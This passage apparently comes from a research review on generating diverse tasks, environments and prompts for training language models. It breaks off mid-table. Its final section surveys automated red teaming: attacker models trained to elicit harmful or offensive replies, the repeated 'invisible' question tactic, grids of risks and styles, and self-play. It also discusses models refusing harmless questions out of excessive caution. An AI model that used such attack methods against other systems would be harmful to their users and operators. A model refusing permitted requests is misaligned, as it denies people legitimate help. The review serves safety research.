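| Original problems, chosen at random | 85.4 ± 1.0 | 51.6 ± 2.0 | 62.6 ± 4.2 |
| Original problems, chosen by learnability | 87.6 ± 0.9 | 46.4 ± 2.0 | 63.2 ± 4.2 |
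| DéjàQ, setting changes only | 94.1 ± 0.7 | 64.4 ± 1.9 | 67.4 ± 4.1 |
| DéjàQ, all changes | 94.1 ± 0.7 | 65.5 ± 1.9 | 69.6 ± 4.0 |

DéjàQ clearly improved performance on the standard test. The gain on the hardest variant was smaller, at 2.9 points, and the 1.6-point gain on MATH-500 is well within the margin of error. With 500 test questions, chance alone would produce a range of about four points, not counting variation between training runs.

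Both simpler schemes made the model worse, by as much as 16.2 points on the hardest variant. Röpke and colleagues think further training on basic problems probably disrupted what the model had already learned from carefully chosen data. DéjàQ's lead of 13.9 to 19.1 points over these schemes on the hardest variant therefore mostly reflects the harm from training on the original problems. Comparing DéjàQ with the model before this further training is a better measure of DéjàQ's own effect.

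The scheme that chose original problems by learnability used the same archive process as DéjàQ but did not rewrite any problems. Its poor results show that an archive and a learnability score are not enough without new problems. The experiment did not test having the model rewrite problems without sorting them into cells, so we can't tell how much the archive's variety contributed to DéjàQ's gains.

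DéjàQ also required more computation. The processor that generated answers and rewrites was busy about 52% of the time with all three changes, compared with 3% when training on randomly chosen original problems. Runs with rewriting were consistently slower, but the researchers did not report by how much.

### Flawed problems with high scores

Röpke and colleagues measured how often rewriting produced invalid problems by running the archive for 100 rounds without training the model and having GPT-5-mini check the results. They did this with the original model and with the models that DéjàQ had trained.

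| Changes | Invalid with the original model | Invalid with the trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Setting only | 22.2% | 35.7% |
| All | 43.7% | 36.6% |

A learnability score should remove some of these problems. If a stored answer is wrong and the solver never gives it, the solve rate is zero and so is the learnability. Problems with higher scores were less likely to be invalid with the original model, but with the trained models, the highest-scoring problems were more likely to be invalid.

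The fog problem shows how a flawed problem can get a high learnability score. The stored answer to the symbolic version is 384 minutes, which is correct if the fog's speed falls steadily over time. If the speed falls steadily with distance, the answer is about 399 minutes, and the wording allows either reading. A solver that chose each reading half the time would have a solve rate of 0.5, which gives the highest possible learnability. R-Zero's difficulty filter kept ambiguous questions for the same reason. As the solver masters the clear problems, their learnability falls toward zero and the ambiguous ones rank highest.

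Another of the paper's tests supports this explanation. The researchers had models rewrite 200 problems ten times in a row, without selecting any by score. The trained models produced fewer invalid problems than the original model, and more rewrites did not lead to more errors. So the trained models had probably not become worse at rewriting, and the selection for high learnability is a more likely reason for the concentration of flawed problems.

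Röpke and colleagues attribute the reversal to the growing difficulty of writing new, correct problems for a stronger solver, and they recommend training the model to write problems as well as solve them. But rewarding only learnability would also encourage ambiguous problems, so the proposer would need a separate validity check, such as the one in R-Quest.

### Choosing the descriptors

An archive preserves variety only in the features its designers chose, known as behavior descriptors. DéjàQ's grid has a single feature, the setting of the story, with eight categories: personal life, professional, economic, recreational, events, scientific, technical and environmental. The original fog problem belongs in the environmental category and its rewritten copy in the scientific one, although both require the same calculation. The archive would count as full even if all eight categories contained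 versions of one exercise.

The grid can also remove useful variety. The symbolic version of the fog problem requires a different method, but it is still an environmental problem, so it competes for space with the original. If its learnability is lower, the archive may discard it and lose the new method. This matters because a model in the experiment by Jung and colleagues described earlier learned more from problems with varied reasoning than from those with varied settings.

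Problems can also vary in ways that the archive's cells don't track. During DéjàQ's development, smaller models sometimes rewrote English problems in Spanish or in a mixture of the two. Training on these problems did not improve scores on the English benchmarks. They would extend coverage for a model that should also work in Spanish, though not for one that only needs English, but the archive's score would be the same in either case.

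Lehman and Stanley's maze experiments suggest which simplifications are safe. They divided the hard maze into squares and treated all final positions within a square as the same behavior. Even with only 16 squares, novelty search consistently solved the maze, though it needed about three times as many trials. It did much worse when they described each robot only by its distance from the exit, solving the maze in 11 of 40 runs. This descriptor treated positions equally far from the exit as the same, even if they were on opposite sides of a wall.

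A coarse descriptor can therefore work if it groups items that could lead to similar discoveries. Story settings don't do this for mathematics, because problems about percentages, rates and areas can all take place in a shop. SPARQ's skill labels are better suited, but they cover only the 100 most common skills in the original problems, so a rare skill has no cell of its own.

For a model that must do more than solve problems, one feature could be the type of response a prompt calls for, such as calculating an answer, asking for missing information or declining. Questions that omit a necessary fact would then have their own cell, so ordinary problems could not displace them. As with target tasks, designers would still have to think of each category.

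### Descriptors from a model

Models can suggest categories that designers might miss. *EliteReplay* (Moussa, Lee and Kumar, 2026) used a model to suggest categories for an archive of solutions instead of problems. The model being trained had to turn questions into database queries in SQL. Before training, a separate labeling model used sample solutions to list general approaches, including some that did not appear in the samples. The archive grouped correct solutions by approach and by structural features, such as whether a query contained another query.

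The archive helped the search find rare approaches. Requesting approaches that were missing for a question filled more than twice as many cells as the initial samples had. A 4-billion-parameter model was then trained with GRPO and, at the same time, on the archived solutions so that it would not forget them.

The researchers judged the results with a different rule, which identifies a query's strategy from its grammatical structure. Over 128 attempts per question, the model trained with EliteReplay found an average of 9.1 different correct strategies, compared with 6.2 for a rival method, MaxRL. The two methods solved nearly the same share of questions at least once (74.8% and 73.7%). EliteReplay also preserved 62% of the original model's strategies, while the four other training methods each preserved at most 39%.

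Using one measure to build the archive and another to evaluate it makes these results more convincing. The two measures are not fully independent, though, since both depend on features such as nested queries. The method would be harder to apply to word problems, which have no formal grammar that shows what reasoning they require. R-Diverse's solution programs are one possible substitute for such a grammar.

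### Archives that grow without spreading

Some systems don't use fixed categories. *QD-Rec* (Ishida, Makino and Sugiura, 2026) builds an archive of recommendations, such as companies that Disney might buy, each with a reason. A language model compares each new recommendation with the three in the archive that have the closest embeddings. If the model classifies the new recommendation as novel, it is added to the archive. Otherwise, it replaces its nearest neighbor only if it wins a direct comparison.

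The archives kept growing over 1,000 evaluations, but the average distance between their entries changed little after about the first 100. Ishida and colleagues suggest that later entries differed enough from their neighbors to be added but lay within the region the archive already spanned. A training archive could likewise gain thousands of problems without reaching a new part of the task space.

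Average distance can also miss differences in coverage. In the Disney test, the full system stored 214 recommendations, while a version that picked companies at random stored 135. The average distance was almost the same in both archives (0.352 and 0.353), but the larger one filled 26% of the cells on a two-dimensional map and the smaller one filled 18%, so at least some of the extra recommendations were in new places.

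The figures also depend heavily on the embedding model. When a weaker model wrote the Disney recommendations, the average distance was about 0.32 under one embedding model and 0.52 under another. A developer who changed embedding models during training could mistake the difference for an increase in variety.

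## Environments that change together with the learner

Even an archive of problems that covers many subjects and settings may contain only questions that call for a single answer. Many language models now work as agents, which take a series of actions, such as running code or calling a booking service, and see each result before choosing the next action. Training them requires whole environments. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) defines an environment by its possible states, the actions open to the agent, the rules by which actions change the state, what the agent can observe, and the reward.

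Suppose a proposer writes a prompt in which a customer wants a refund for a flight. A generated environment would add a database of bookings, the airline's refund rules, and a program that checks the database at the end. This environment can call for several kinds of behavior, such as asking for a missing booking number or refusing a refund that the rules forbid. More can also go wrong than with a prompt alone. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) argues that generated tasks must stay diverse, solvable and relevant, and that an environment must also behave like the real situation.

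### POET

Researchers first generated environments for simulated robots. Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2019), in *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)*, trained two-legged walkers to cross obstacle courses. A few numbers describe each course, including the heights of its stumps, the widths of its gaps and the roughness of its ground. A small neural network controls each walker. POET starts with one flat course and one untrained walker, then repeats three steps:

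1. It picks courses whose walkers score at least 200 and makes copies with some of the numbers changed. It admits a copy only if its initial walker scores between 50 and 300, so that the course is neither too hard nor too easy. The most novel courses have priority.
2. It trains each walker on its own course.
3. It tests the walkers on one another's courses. If a visiting walker does better than the resident, either immediately or after one training step, a copy of the visitor takes over.

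In the main experiments, POET kept up to 20 active courses and retired the oldest to make room. A walker solves a course by reaching the end with a score of at least 230.

Wang and colleagues used the same learning algorithm to train new walkers from scratch on difficult courses that POET had created and solved. The best scores in five attempts were 17.9 on a course with wide gaps, 39.6 on rough ground and 13.6 on high stumps. The walkers had learned to stop in front of obstacles to avoid the 100-point penalty for falling.

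The researchers also tried a gradual approach, starting walkers on flat ground and making the obstacles harder step by step toward a chosen course. With as much computation as POET had needed to solve that course, this often worked at the easiest of three difficulty levels but failed at the two harder ones. The comparison favors POET, because every target course was one it had already solved. The experiments are good evidence that direct routes can fail, but Wang and colleagues acknowledge that POET can't guarantee reaching a course that someone specifies in advance.

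Transfer between courses explains much of the difference. In one run, a walker on flat ground learned to shuffle forward in a crouch. Its copy on a course with small stumps had to stand up to get over them, and POET later moved this upright walker back to the flat course. After further training it scored 349 there, while the crouching walker reached 309 with the same amount of training. With transfer turned off, POET solved no courses at the highest difficulty level.

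They also measured coverage by drawing 1,000 random courses at each difficulty level and calculating the distance from each to the nearest difficult course that POET had created and solved. These distances were significantly smaller with transfer than without it. The task space here contains only difficult courses, so a system could improve its result by solving harder courses without producing more kinds of course at each level of difficulty.

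### Judging novelty by how agents perform

The original POET can only combine a few obstacle types, so it eventually runs out of new courses. *Enhanced POET* (Wang, Lehman and colleagues, 2020) replaces the fixed list of numbers describing each course with small neural networks that generate the terrain. It also stops measuring novelty by obstacle sizes, because a measure tied to preselected features limits which courses can count as new.

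Their replacement compares courses by how all the current and archived walkers rank on them. It first clips extreme scores, since complete failure and effortless success are weak evidence of what a walker could learn. It then converts the scores into ranks from −0.5 to 0.5 and applies the novelty search formula to the ranks, using five neighbors.

For example, suppose walkers A, B and C have ranks of 0.5, 0 and −0.5 on flat ground. C walks with one leg raised, which wastes energy on flat ground but helps it step over stumps. On a course with stumps, the ranks become −0.5, 0 and 0.5. The distance between the two courses is √(1² + 0² + 1²), or about 1.41. A steeper course that lowered every score but kept the same order would have a distance of zero from the flat one.

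This measure distinguishes a new kind of challenge from a harder version of an old one, which solve rates alone can't do. Language-model training could use it too, with several solvers in place of the walkers. But it detects only differences that affect the current solvers' ranks. If every solver guesses when a question omits a necessary fact, they all fail such questions equally, so their ranks can't be used to detect the missing skill.

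### Regret and impossible tasks

POET changes its courses at random. Another approach trains a designer to create environments that expose the learner's weaknesses. The simplest method is to reward the designer when the learner scores low, but this can produce tasks that are far too hard, as Sygkounas, Hazra and colleagues (2026) explain in *COvolve*. For example, an impossible maze would earn the designer the maximum reward.

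PAIRED, which Dennis, Jaques and colleagues introduced in 2020, rewards the designer for regret instead. Regret is the gap between the best achievable score and the learner's score. Since the best score is usually unknown, PAIRED trains a second agent and uses its score as an estimate:

estimated regret = second agent's score − learner's score

The designer and the second agent both try to increase this gap, while the learner tries to reduce it. The table compares the two rewards for mazes where scores run from 0 to 1.

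| Maze | Second agent | Learner | Reward for a low score | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No route to the exit | 0 | 0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Very easy | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Hard for the learner only | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Solvable, but too hard for both | 0 | 0 | 1.0 | 0 |

The impossible maze earns the designer nothing because the second agent fails too. The designer does best with a maze that one agent has learned to solve and the other has not. The drawback of using an estimate is that a solvable maze also earns nothing if neither agent can solve it, as the last row shows. The designer would therefore have no reason to test a weakness that both agents share.

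Nothing in this reward favors variety. If mazes with long corridors produce the largest gap, the designer can keep building them until the learner catches up. As in self-play with prompts, the learner's progress then leads the designer to switch to another kind of maze, but it may be one the designer has built before.

ACCEL, which Parker-Holder, Jiang and colleagues introduced in 2022, has no trained designer. It stores levels where the learner's estimated regret is high, makes small edits such as adding or removing a wall, and keeps an edited level if its estimated regret is also high. It estimates regret from the learner's own prediction errors, so it doesn't need a second agent. Levels can grow more complex over many edits, much as they do in POET, but ACCEL trains one general learner instead of a specialist for each level. DéjàQ's archive of rewritten math problems works in a similar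 way, with learnability in place of regret.

A grid can add the variety that regret alone does not provide. MADRID, one of the systems in Samvelyan's *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2024), tests a trained football-playing program by searching for situations where it does badly. It does not train the program further. Like MAP-Elites, MADRID uses a grid, with 160 cells for different positions of the ball on the pitch. For each rival program used for comparison, it keeps high-regret situations in every cell.

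### A language model that judges what is interesting

Regret and learnability don't measure whether a task is worth learning. In a game where players gather materials, collecting two, three or four pieces of wood could count as three learnable tasks, and a system could add such tasks forever. OMNI, which Zhang, Lehman and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses a language model to avoid this. OMNI first measures learning progress, or how much the agent's success rate on each task is changing, to find tasks the agent seems able to learn. The language model is then given a list of tasks the agent already does well and picks which of the others would be interestingly different. The agent practices those more often. In the original experiments, this worked better than choosing tasks at random or by learning progress alone.

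OMNI chooses from a list of tasks, whereas OMNI-EPIC (Faldor, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) creates its own. A language model reads descriptions of related earlier tasks, proposes a new one in ordinary words, and writes a program for the simulated world, including the reward and the test for success. In a separate request, a model judges whether the task is interesting compared with similar ones in the archive. If it is, a simulated robot trains on it. The archive records failures as well as successes, so later proposals can take into account what was too hard. Because the tasks are programs, they can vary in more ways than a fixed set of obstacle sizes would allow.

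The model's judgment has its own limits. Gaps in the taxonomies that Davidson and colleagues tested suggest that models can overlook whole kinds of task. Recognizing an interesting task is probably easier than thinking of one, but OMNI-EPIC relies on language models for both, and a judge can't approve a task that no model proposes. A judge could also reject a necessary task because it seems uninteresting. For example, a word problem that omits a fact calls for different behavior, but it may look like a defective copy of an ordinary problem.

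### AC/DC's two archives

*Discovering Novel LLM Experts via Task-Capability Coevolution* (Dai, Meinardus and colleagues, 2026) describes AC/DC, a Sakana AI system that co-evolves language models and tasks. The system keeps one archive of models and another of tasks, and each influences the other over 50 generations.

The model archive starts with three versions of one base model: a general assistant, a specialist in code and a specialist in mathematics. To create a new model, a program calculates how two parents' parameters differ from the base model's, then adds a weighted mixture of those differences to the base. It sometimes also adds random noise. The models receive no further training on examples. Each generation produces eight new models, and up to 16 models remain as parents.

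AC/DC tests the models on up to 250 current tasks and records which tasks each model solves. It always keeps the best overall model, then favors models that solve tasks the higher-scoring models fail, so a weaker model can survive. Another language model checks samples of each new model's output and removes models that produce gibberish.

The evolved models do not write the tasks. A separate and much larger model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, does this every five generations:

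1. It receives an existing task and three others for reference. If the current models mostly solve the existing task, it writes a harder one, and if they mostly fail, an easier one. It can also write a new kind of task.
2. A program finds the three most similar tasks in the full archive by their embeddings, and a judging model decides whether the new task is different enough.
3. The large model tries to solve its own task and repairs faults in the question or scoring program.
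4. AC/DC removes tasks that none of the evolved models can solve and restores their parents.

At the end, AC/DC selects a team of three or eight models that together solve as many of the archived tasks as possible. Dai and colleagues evaluate the team on standard benchmarks by its coverage, which they define as

coverage = questions that at least one model answers correctly ÷ all questions

Suppose one model answers questions 1 to 6 out of ten correctly and another answers only 7 and 8. Their combined coverage is 80%, although the better model alone scores 60%. Adding a third model that answers questions 1 to 5 would not raise it. This kind of coverage measures what a group of models can do. A system can raise it without raising the coverage of its prompt set, which measures what a model gets to practice, and vice versa.

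### AC/DC compared with repeated sampling

A single model also gives different answers when asked repeatedly, so a fair test must give every method the same number of attempts. The table shows AC/DC's lead in coverage, in percentage points averaged over eight benchmarks. "Specialists" are the three starting models, "general" is the starting assistant alone, and "larger" is a bigger model, usually from the same family, that answered only once.

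| Family | Specialists, 3 answers | Specialists, 8 answers | General, 3 answers | General, 8 answers | Larger vs. team of 3 | Larger vs. team of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 7B | +2.1 | −2.7 | −0.4 | −1.0 | +0.7 | +8.8 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | +4.4 | −0.4 | +0.4 | +0.6 | +3.9 | +9.8 |
| Qwen3 14B | −0.2 | −0.8 | +0.5 | +1.5 | +4.2 | +9.5 |
| DeepSeek V1 7B | +9.7 | +6.7 | +9.4 | +7.0 | +2.0 | +12.7 |
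| Llama 3 8B | −1.3 | – | −2.6 | −4.1 | −5.1 | +3.2 |

The large leads in the last column come mostly from comparing eight attempts with one. With Qwen2.5, eight samples from the general model beat the 72-billion-parameter model by 9.2 points, and the evolved team added only 0.6 points to that lead.

AC/DC's lead over eight answers from the general model averaged 2.0 points across the four model families in the main results, but most of that came from DeepSeek. The lead averaged 0.4 points across the other three. Including Llama 3, which Dai and colleagues discuss separately as a case where the starting models merged poorly, lowers the overall average to 0.8.

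Sampling eight answers in total from the three specialists did better than AC/DC in three of the four model families tested. Dai and colleagues object that this baseline's results depend on an arbitrary split of the eight answers among the specialists. AC/DC's deficit on Qwen3 also comes entirely from one coding benchmark. Still, the baseline requires no evolution, so outside the DeepSeek family there is little evidence that merging models added abilities that sampling the originals could not reach.

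Users usually need one answer, and having to pick it from several removes much of the benefit. When Dai and colleagues used automatic methods to pick the best of eight answers, the evolved teams averaged 1.1 points more than the general model and 0.3 points less than the larger one.

### How much the changing tasks contributed

The comparison between changing and fixed tasks is more relevant to coverage during training. With Qwen2.5, eight-model teams averaged 67.9 when the tasks evolved and 64.3 when they did not. For teams of three, the averages were almost equal, at 60.3 and 60.2. But the researchers did not run the fixed-task version to the end. They used the team from after five generations, before the tasks first changed, and argued that progress would have stalled there. The version with changing tasks ran for 50 generations, so some of its lead may come from more rounds of merging.

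The starting tasks had a large effect too. Dai and colleagues began some Qwen2.5 runs with four handwritten tasks and left out a coding task in another run. On four knowledge and reasoning benchmarks, eight-model teams averaged 57.6 with the coding task and 61.2 without it, while eight answers from the general model averaged 59.8. The main results match the run without the coding task, so AC/DC's small lead on Qwen2.5 depended partly on which starting tasks the researchers chose.

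The tasks AC/DC generated became more varied, and included short stories, legal arguments, database queries and proofs. The Vendi score of the full archive rose throughout a run with Qwen2 models, but by less with each update. When the researchers allowed only harder tasks or new kinds of task, AC/DC mostly generated harder ones until about generation 35. At generation 45, it added 23 harder tasks and 48 new kinds, apparently because the models had reached their limits on the existing kinds. Dai and colleagues see this as continued innovation, since a judging model still accepted the tasks as new. But the slowing Vendi score could also mean that the archive was gaining tasks without broadening its coverage, as happened with the archives of Ishida and colleagues.

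As a more independent check, three expert reviewers rated 47 generated tasks. They judged 98% correct and only 38% creative. They also judged 69% to be unlike standard benchmark questions, compared with 10% of a sample of real benchmark questions. This shows that most of the tasks were new relative to existing tests, but the reviewers did not assess how much of any larger task space the tasks covered.

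Removing the novelty judge's filter barely changed the final teams' coverage, which fell from 69.0 to 68.6 for teams of eight and from 60.8 to 60.3 for teams of three. This suggests that most of AC/DC's performance came from elsewhere, though it doesn't show whether the judge was too narrow. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that relying on one fixed task writer limits what the system can explore. Using a stronger writer, Qwen3-235B-A22B, did not automatically help. It often ran out of space before finishing a task, and produced 555 tasks compared with over 1,000 from the usual writer.

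### Environments and agents as programs

COvolve, the system that Sygkounas and colleagues developed, has GPT-5.2 write both the environments and the agents as Python programs. The environments are mazes with keys and doors, two-dimensional spaces with obstacles, and streets in a driving simulator. Each round has four steps:

1. GPT-5.2 writes several revisions of the latest agent, and the system keeps the one that does best in the latest environment.
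2. The system tests every agent in every environment so far.
3. It calculates the mixture of agents with the highest success rate in its worst environment.
4. GPT-5.2 writes several revisions of the latest environment, and the system keeps the one where the mixture does worst.

Suppose agent A succeeds in 100% of trials in one environment and 20% in another, while agent B succeeds in 40% and 80%. Using A for a third of the trials and B for the rest gives a success rate of 60% in both environments. A alone would guarantee only 20%, and B alone 40%.

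The mixture protects against forgetting, as it maintained its performance in earlier environments while the latest agent often did worse in them. In a simulated town that neither had encountered, the mixture scored 0.71 and the latest agent 0.62, averaged over two runs. Both had perfect scores on three standard mazes, but these were much easier than the mazes COvolve had generated. As with POET, gradual progression mattered, because GPT-5.2 could not write a successful agent directly for the hardest environments.

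COvolve does little to encourage variety. Each environment is a revision of the one before, so the system develops a single sequence of environments, whereas POET develops many courses in parallel. COvolve chooses among revisions only by how badly the agents do. Because it uses the reward that favors impossible tasks, it also has to restrict GPT-5.2 to prewritten functions that guarantee a solution. The main results measure success and forgetting but not how much the environments differ, and Sygkounas and colleagues list stronger diversity checks as future work.

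### Harder environments and more kinds of environment

Li, Jin and colleagues distinguish environments that evolve by becoming more difficult from those that evolve by covering a wider range of situations. For example, a maze generator could go from one locked door to six that the agent must open in the right order. The mazes would be much harder, and their programs would be longer and more complex, but an agent that should also handle moving obstacles would still get no practice with them. Generating one easy maze with moving obstacles would extend coverage without raising difficulty.

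Difficulty and coverage can support each other. POET's walkers needed skills from several kinds of course to solve the hardest ones, and AC/DC turned to new kinds of task when its models could no longer manage harder ones. But a falling success rate is evidence only of difficulty. To measure coverage separately, researchers could sort environments by kind and solve rate, then count the kinds at each level of difficulty.

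Recent systems for language-model agents focus mainly on difficulty and failure. *Co-Evolution in Agentic Systems* (Zong, Liu et al., 2026) describes several tool-use systems that adjust tasks to the agent's success rate or turn its failed attempts into new tasks. *Socratic-SWE* builds software repair tasks from records of the agent's earlier work. *RLAnything* revises tasks and rewards together with the agent in computer use, games and coding. Tasks built from an agent's own attempts are likely to stay near situations it has already met. Some computer-use systems instead explore unfamiliar software and write tasks for the operations they discover, so they can find gaps that no failed attempt would reveal.

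There are established ways to check whether a generated environment works correctly, but Li and colleagues conclude that researchers have done far less to evaluate diversity. For an airline environment, a useful test would count the kinds of situations an agent meets during training, such as missing booking numbers, forbidden refunds and failed payments. A thousand databases with different passengers would add little to that count if every passenger had a valid ticket and a simple request.

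## Self-written prompts in safety training

Safety training aims for conduct that holds on every kind of request, so a single gap can matter more than the average score. An airline's agent that follows the refund rules in almost every situation may still be unsafe to deploy if one kind of request reliably gets it to break them. Suppose developers test a model equally often on 100 kinds of request, and it misbehaves on 1% of requests in each of 99 kinds and on every request of the remaining kind. Its average failure rate is only about 2%, but a person who wants it to misbehave can use that remaining kind every time. A model that failed on 3% of requests of every kind would have a worse average, but no kind of request would reliably make it misbehave.

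Developers look for a model's weaknesses by red teaming, or writing prompts intended to make it misbehave. When a language model writes these prompts, it is the proposer and the tested model is the solver, though safety papers usually call them the attacker and the defender. The proposer typically earns a reward when a judging model rates the solver's response as harmful. This reward doesn't encourage the proposer to find many kinds of weakness or to write harmless requests, which a safe model should still answer well.

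### Early proposers repeated what worked

Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, had Gopher, a DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters, write questions for a chatbot based on the same model. A smaller model judged whether the replies were offensive. The researchers compared four ways of writing questions:

- Simple prompting asked Gopher for a list of questions and produced half a million different ones.
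- Prompting with examples showed Gopher some of those questions, favoring ones that had drawn offensive replies.
- Fine-tuning trained Gopher on the successful questions.
- Reinforcement learning continued from the fine-tuned model, with a reward for offensive replies and a KL penalty for moving away from that model.

The table compares the results with questions that people wrote for the same purpose. Self-BLEU, which measures repeated wording, is scaled from 0 to 100 here.

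| Source of questions | Offensive replies | Self-BLEU | Unique word sequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple prompting | 3.7% | 42.3 | 70.5% |
| Prompting with examples | 7.7% | 44.3 | 66.8% |
| Fine-tuning | 8.7% | 49.8 | 61.6% |
| Reinforcement learning, KL weight 0.4 | 13.9% | 51.8 | 60.5% |
| Reinforcement learning, KL weight 0.35 | 27.7% | 79.3 | 33.3% |
| Reinforcement learning, KL weight 0.3 | 42.3% | 84.4 | 23.3% |
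| People | 11.7% | 48.5 | 69.1% |

Lowering the KL weight from 0.4 to 0.3 tripled the success rate but made the proposer's questions far more repetitive. At the lowest weight, 78% of them contained the word "invisible", because asking what the chatbot would do if it were invisible often worked. A developer who fixed that weakness would have learned little about others.

A proposer can also shift toward one kind of prompt without repeating its words. In another experiment, a 7-billion-parameter proposer saw examples increasingly weighted toward questions that had drawn offensive replies. The rate of offensive replies rose from 4.3% to 13.4%, but the share of questions that were themselves offensive rose from 4.8% to 36.1%. The new set was therefore less useful for finding offensive replies to innocent questions, even though self-BLEU, a measure of repeated wording, barely changed (32.5 to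 33.7).

Perez and colleagues note that a test that finds no failures is evidence of safety only for the range of prompts it covers. They generated hundreds of thousands of questions, partly to include subjects that the question-writing model rarely produced.

### Rewards for novelty

Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024), in *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models*, tried to prevent this repetition by changing the reward. They argued that ordinary reinforcement learning gives a proposer no reason to look further once it has found a few prompts that work. Their reward has five parts:

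reward = harm score − KL penalty + entropy bonus + word novelty + meaning novelty

The entropy bonus is larger for prompts that the proposer was unlikely to write. The word novelty term is the negative of a prompt's self-BLEU score against all prompts from earlier in training, and the meaning novelty term uses the cosine similarity of embeddings instead. A successful prompt therefore loses value each time the proposer writes something like it. R-Diverse later used a similar memory for mathematics problems.

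The proposer, a 137-million-parameter version of GPT-2, had to elicit toxic text from models that continued movie reviews or followed instructions. Hong and colleagues ran each method three times and measured diversity only among the prompts that succeeded. The novelty rewards produced more varied prompts than ordinary reinforcement learning did, as measured by both self-BLEU and embedding distance. The success rate was about the same for movie reviews and higher for instructions, which suggests that exploring more widely helped the proposer find prompts that worked.

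Simpler changes were less effective than the novelty rewards. Raising the KL weight increased variety but reduced success, and raising the sampling temperature gave less variety. The entropy bonus alone slightly increased embedding distance but left self-BLEU unchanged. A reward for word novelty alone improved both measures, even though that version had no reward for embedding distance. This is better evidence than the main result, because the full method trained the proposer on nearly the same two measures that the researchers used to evaluate it.

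Llama 2, a Meta model trained to avoid toxic output, had given no toxic responses on a standard set of prompts, but the new method found 196 prompts whose responses a classifier labeled toxic. The four examples in the main text raise doubts about those labels. All four prompts are harmless questions, and the responses are confused refusals or corrections. One tells the user that becoming a doctor is not realistic because the user is a language model, and the classifier gave it a 94% chance of being toxic. These responses show excessive caution, which is a real fault, but they are not toxic. A search for novelty can therefore fill a prompt set with the classifier's mistakes.

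Diversity rewards can also make training unstable. In *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026), adding a diversity term in one setup made successful prompts more varied and improved results outside the training domain, but slightly worsened results inside it. With a different solver, judge and training length, the same term made training collapse.

### A grid of risks and styles

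*Rainbow Teaming* (2024) describes a way to specify in advance how the prompts should differ. It uses the MAP-Elites algorithm to fill a grid, with categories of risk on one axis and styles of writing on the other. For example, one cell could be for requests about fraud written in slang. The process repeats four steps:

1. The program picks a stored prompt and a target cell, favoring cells that are empty or contain weak prompts.
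2. A language model rewrites the prompt to fit the target cell's risk and style.
3. The tested model responds to the new prompt.
4. A judging model compares this response with the response to the prompt already in the cell, and the program keeps the prompt that led to the more harmful one. If the cell is empty, a successful new prompt can fill it.

If the proposer that Perez and colleagues trained had filled a grid like this, questions about invisibility could have dominated only the cells they belonged to. Developers could also have used the empty cells to see which combinations still lacked a successful prompt. An empty cell doesn't prove that the model is safe there, because the search may have been too weak.

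This archive, like others, has no cell for a style that nobody listed. The number of cells also limits how many prompts one run can produce, although a run can still yield hundreds. Developers can raise this limit by adding categories or storing several prompts in each cell.

Developers can then fine-tune the tested model on the archive's prompts, paired with safe responses. According to Samvelyan, one of the method's creators, developers used Rainbow Teaming to evaluate and improve the safety of Meta's Llama 3 models. After this kind of training, fewer failures on new prompts from the same grid would show that the model had learned to handle the listed risks and styles. To test whether the improvement extends to other styles, developers could leave a few styles out of fine-tuning entirely and see whether failures fall for those too.

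### One model in both roles

Prompts collected to attack one version of a model become less useful as the model improves. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by training the proposer and solver together. Its system, Self-RedTeam, uses a single model for both roles. It starts from 26,000 seed requests, half of them harmful and half harmless but similar in form. The model rewrites a seed as the proposer, aiming to make the solver handle it badly, and then responds as the solver without seeing the proposer's reasoning.

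A classifier then labels whether the prompt is harmful, whether the response is harmful, and whether the response is a refusal. The solver earns rewards for harmless responses, for refusing harmful prompts and for answering harmless ones. The proposer receives the opposite reward for each of these outcomes, plus a reward for preserving the seed's intent. The harmless seeds prevent the solver from succeeding by refusing everything, and they let the proposer earn rewards for eliciting unnecessary refusals as well as harmful responses.

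Liu and colleagues prove that a simplified version of this game would end with a safe model. Suppose a refusal earns the solver zero and a harmful response earns it less. In a Nash equilibrium, neither role can do better by changing its behavior alone. If the solver still gave a harmful response to some prompt, the proposer would use that prompt, and the solver could then do better by refusing it. The solver therefore gives no harmful responses at equilibrium.

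The proof depends on coverage because it assumes that the proposer will exploit any weakness in the solver. A proposer that writes only a few kinds of prompt could leave the solver with weaknesses that never lower its reward, and training would appear to have settled. The result also defines safety by the judge's ratings. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that training is unlikely to reach an exact equilibrium.

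In the experiments, a changing solver led to more varied prompts. GPT-4o sorted the prompts into 35 known tactics. When the proposer trained against a fixed solver, 86.3% of its prompts used a single tactic. In self-play, no tactic accounted for more than 30%, and the effective number of tactics was 4.6 instead of 1.9, still a small part of the 35. Diversity measured with embeddings was 17.8% higher. But a version of self-play without hidden reasoning produced the least varied prompts of all, so a changing solver was not enough by itself.

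### Whether a changing solver prevents narrowing

Joint training also narrowed the prompts in other experiments. In *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, Tava (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter proposer against a smaller solver from a different model family, rewarding the proposer only for success. Tava measured retained diversity as the average embedding distance between prompts written for the same harmful request, divided by the average before training.

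After 24 updates to the proposer and 12 to the solver, three runs retained 0.63, 0.61 and 0.63 of their original diversity. Meanwhile, the share of requests for which the first prompt succeeded against the original solver rose from at most 4% to between 58% and 85%. The prompts also grew longer, which may explain part of the measured loss in diversity, since longer prompts tend to have more similar embeddings. Comparing prompts of similar length gave 0.71, 0.68 and 0.72, but those estimates are less certain.

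Two of the runs first became more varied, reaching 1.41 and 1.66 before they declined, so a short experiment could have led to the opposite conclusion. The single figure also did not reflect differences in strategy. The first and third runs both retained 0.63 of their diversity, but 79% of successful prompts at the end of the first run belonged to one family of tactics, while the largest family in the third run had only 32%.

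Tava's follow-up, *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026), compared three versions of the loop to find the cause. The last column gives the share of the proposer's test prompts that succeeded against the original solver.

| Version | Diversity retained after 12 updates | After 24 updates | Success after 24 updates |
|---|---|---|---|
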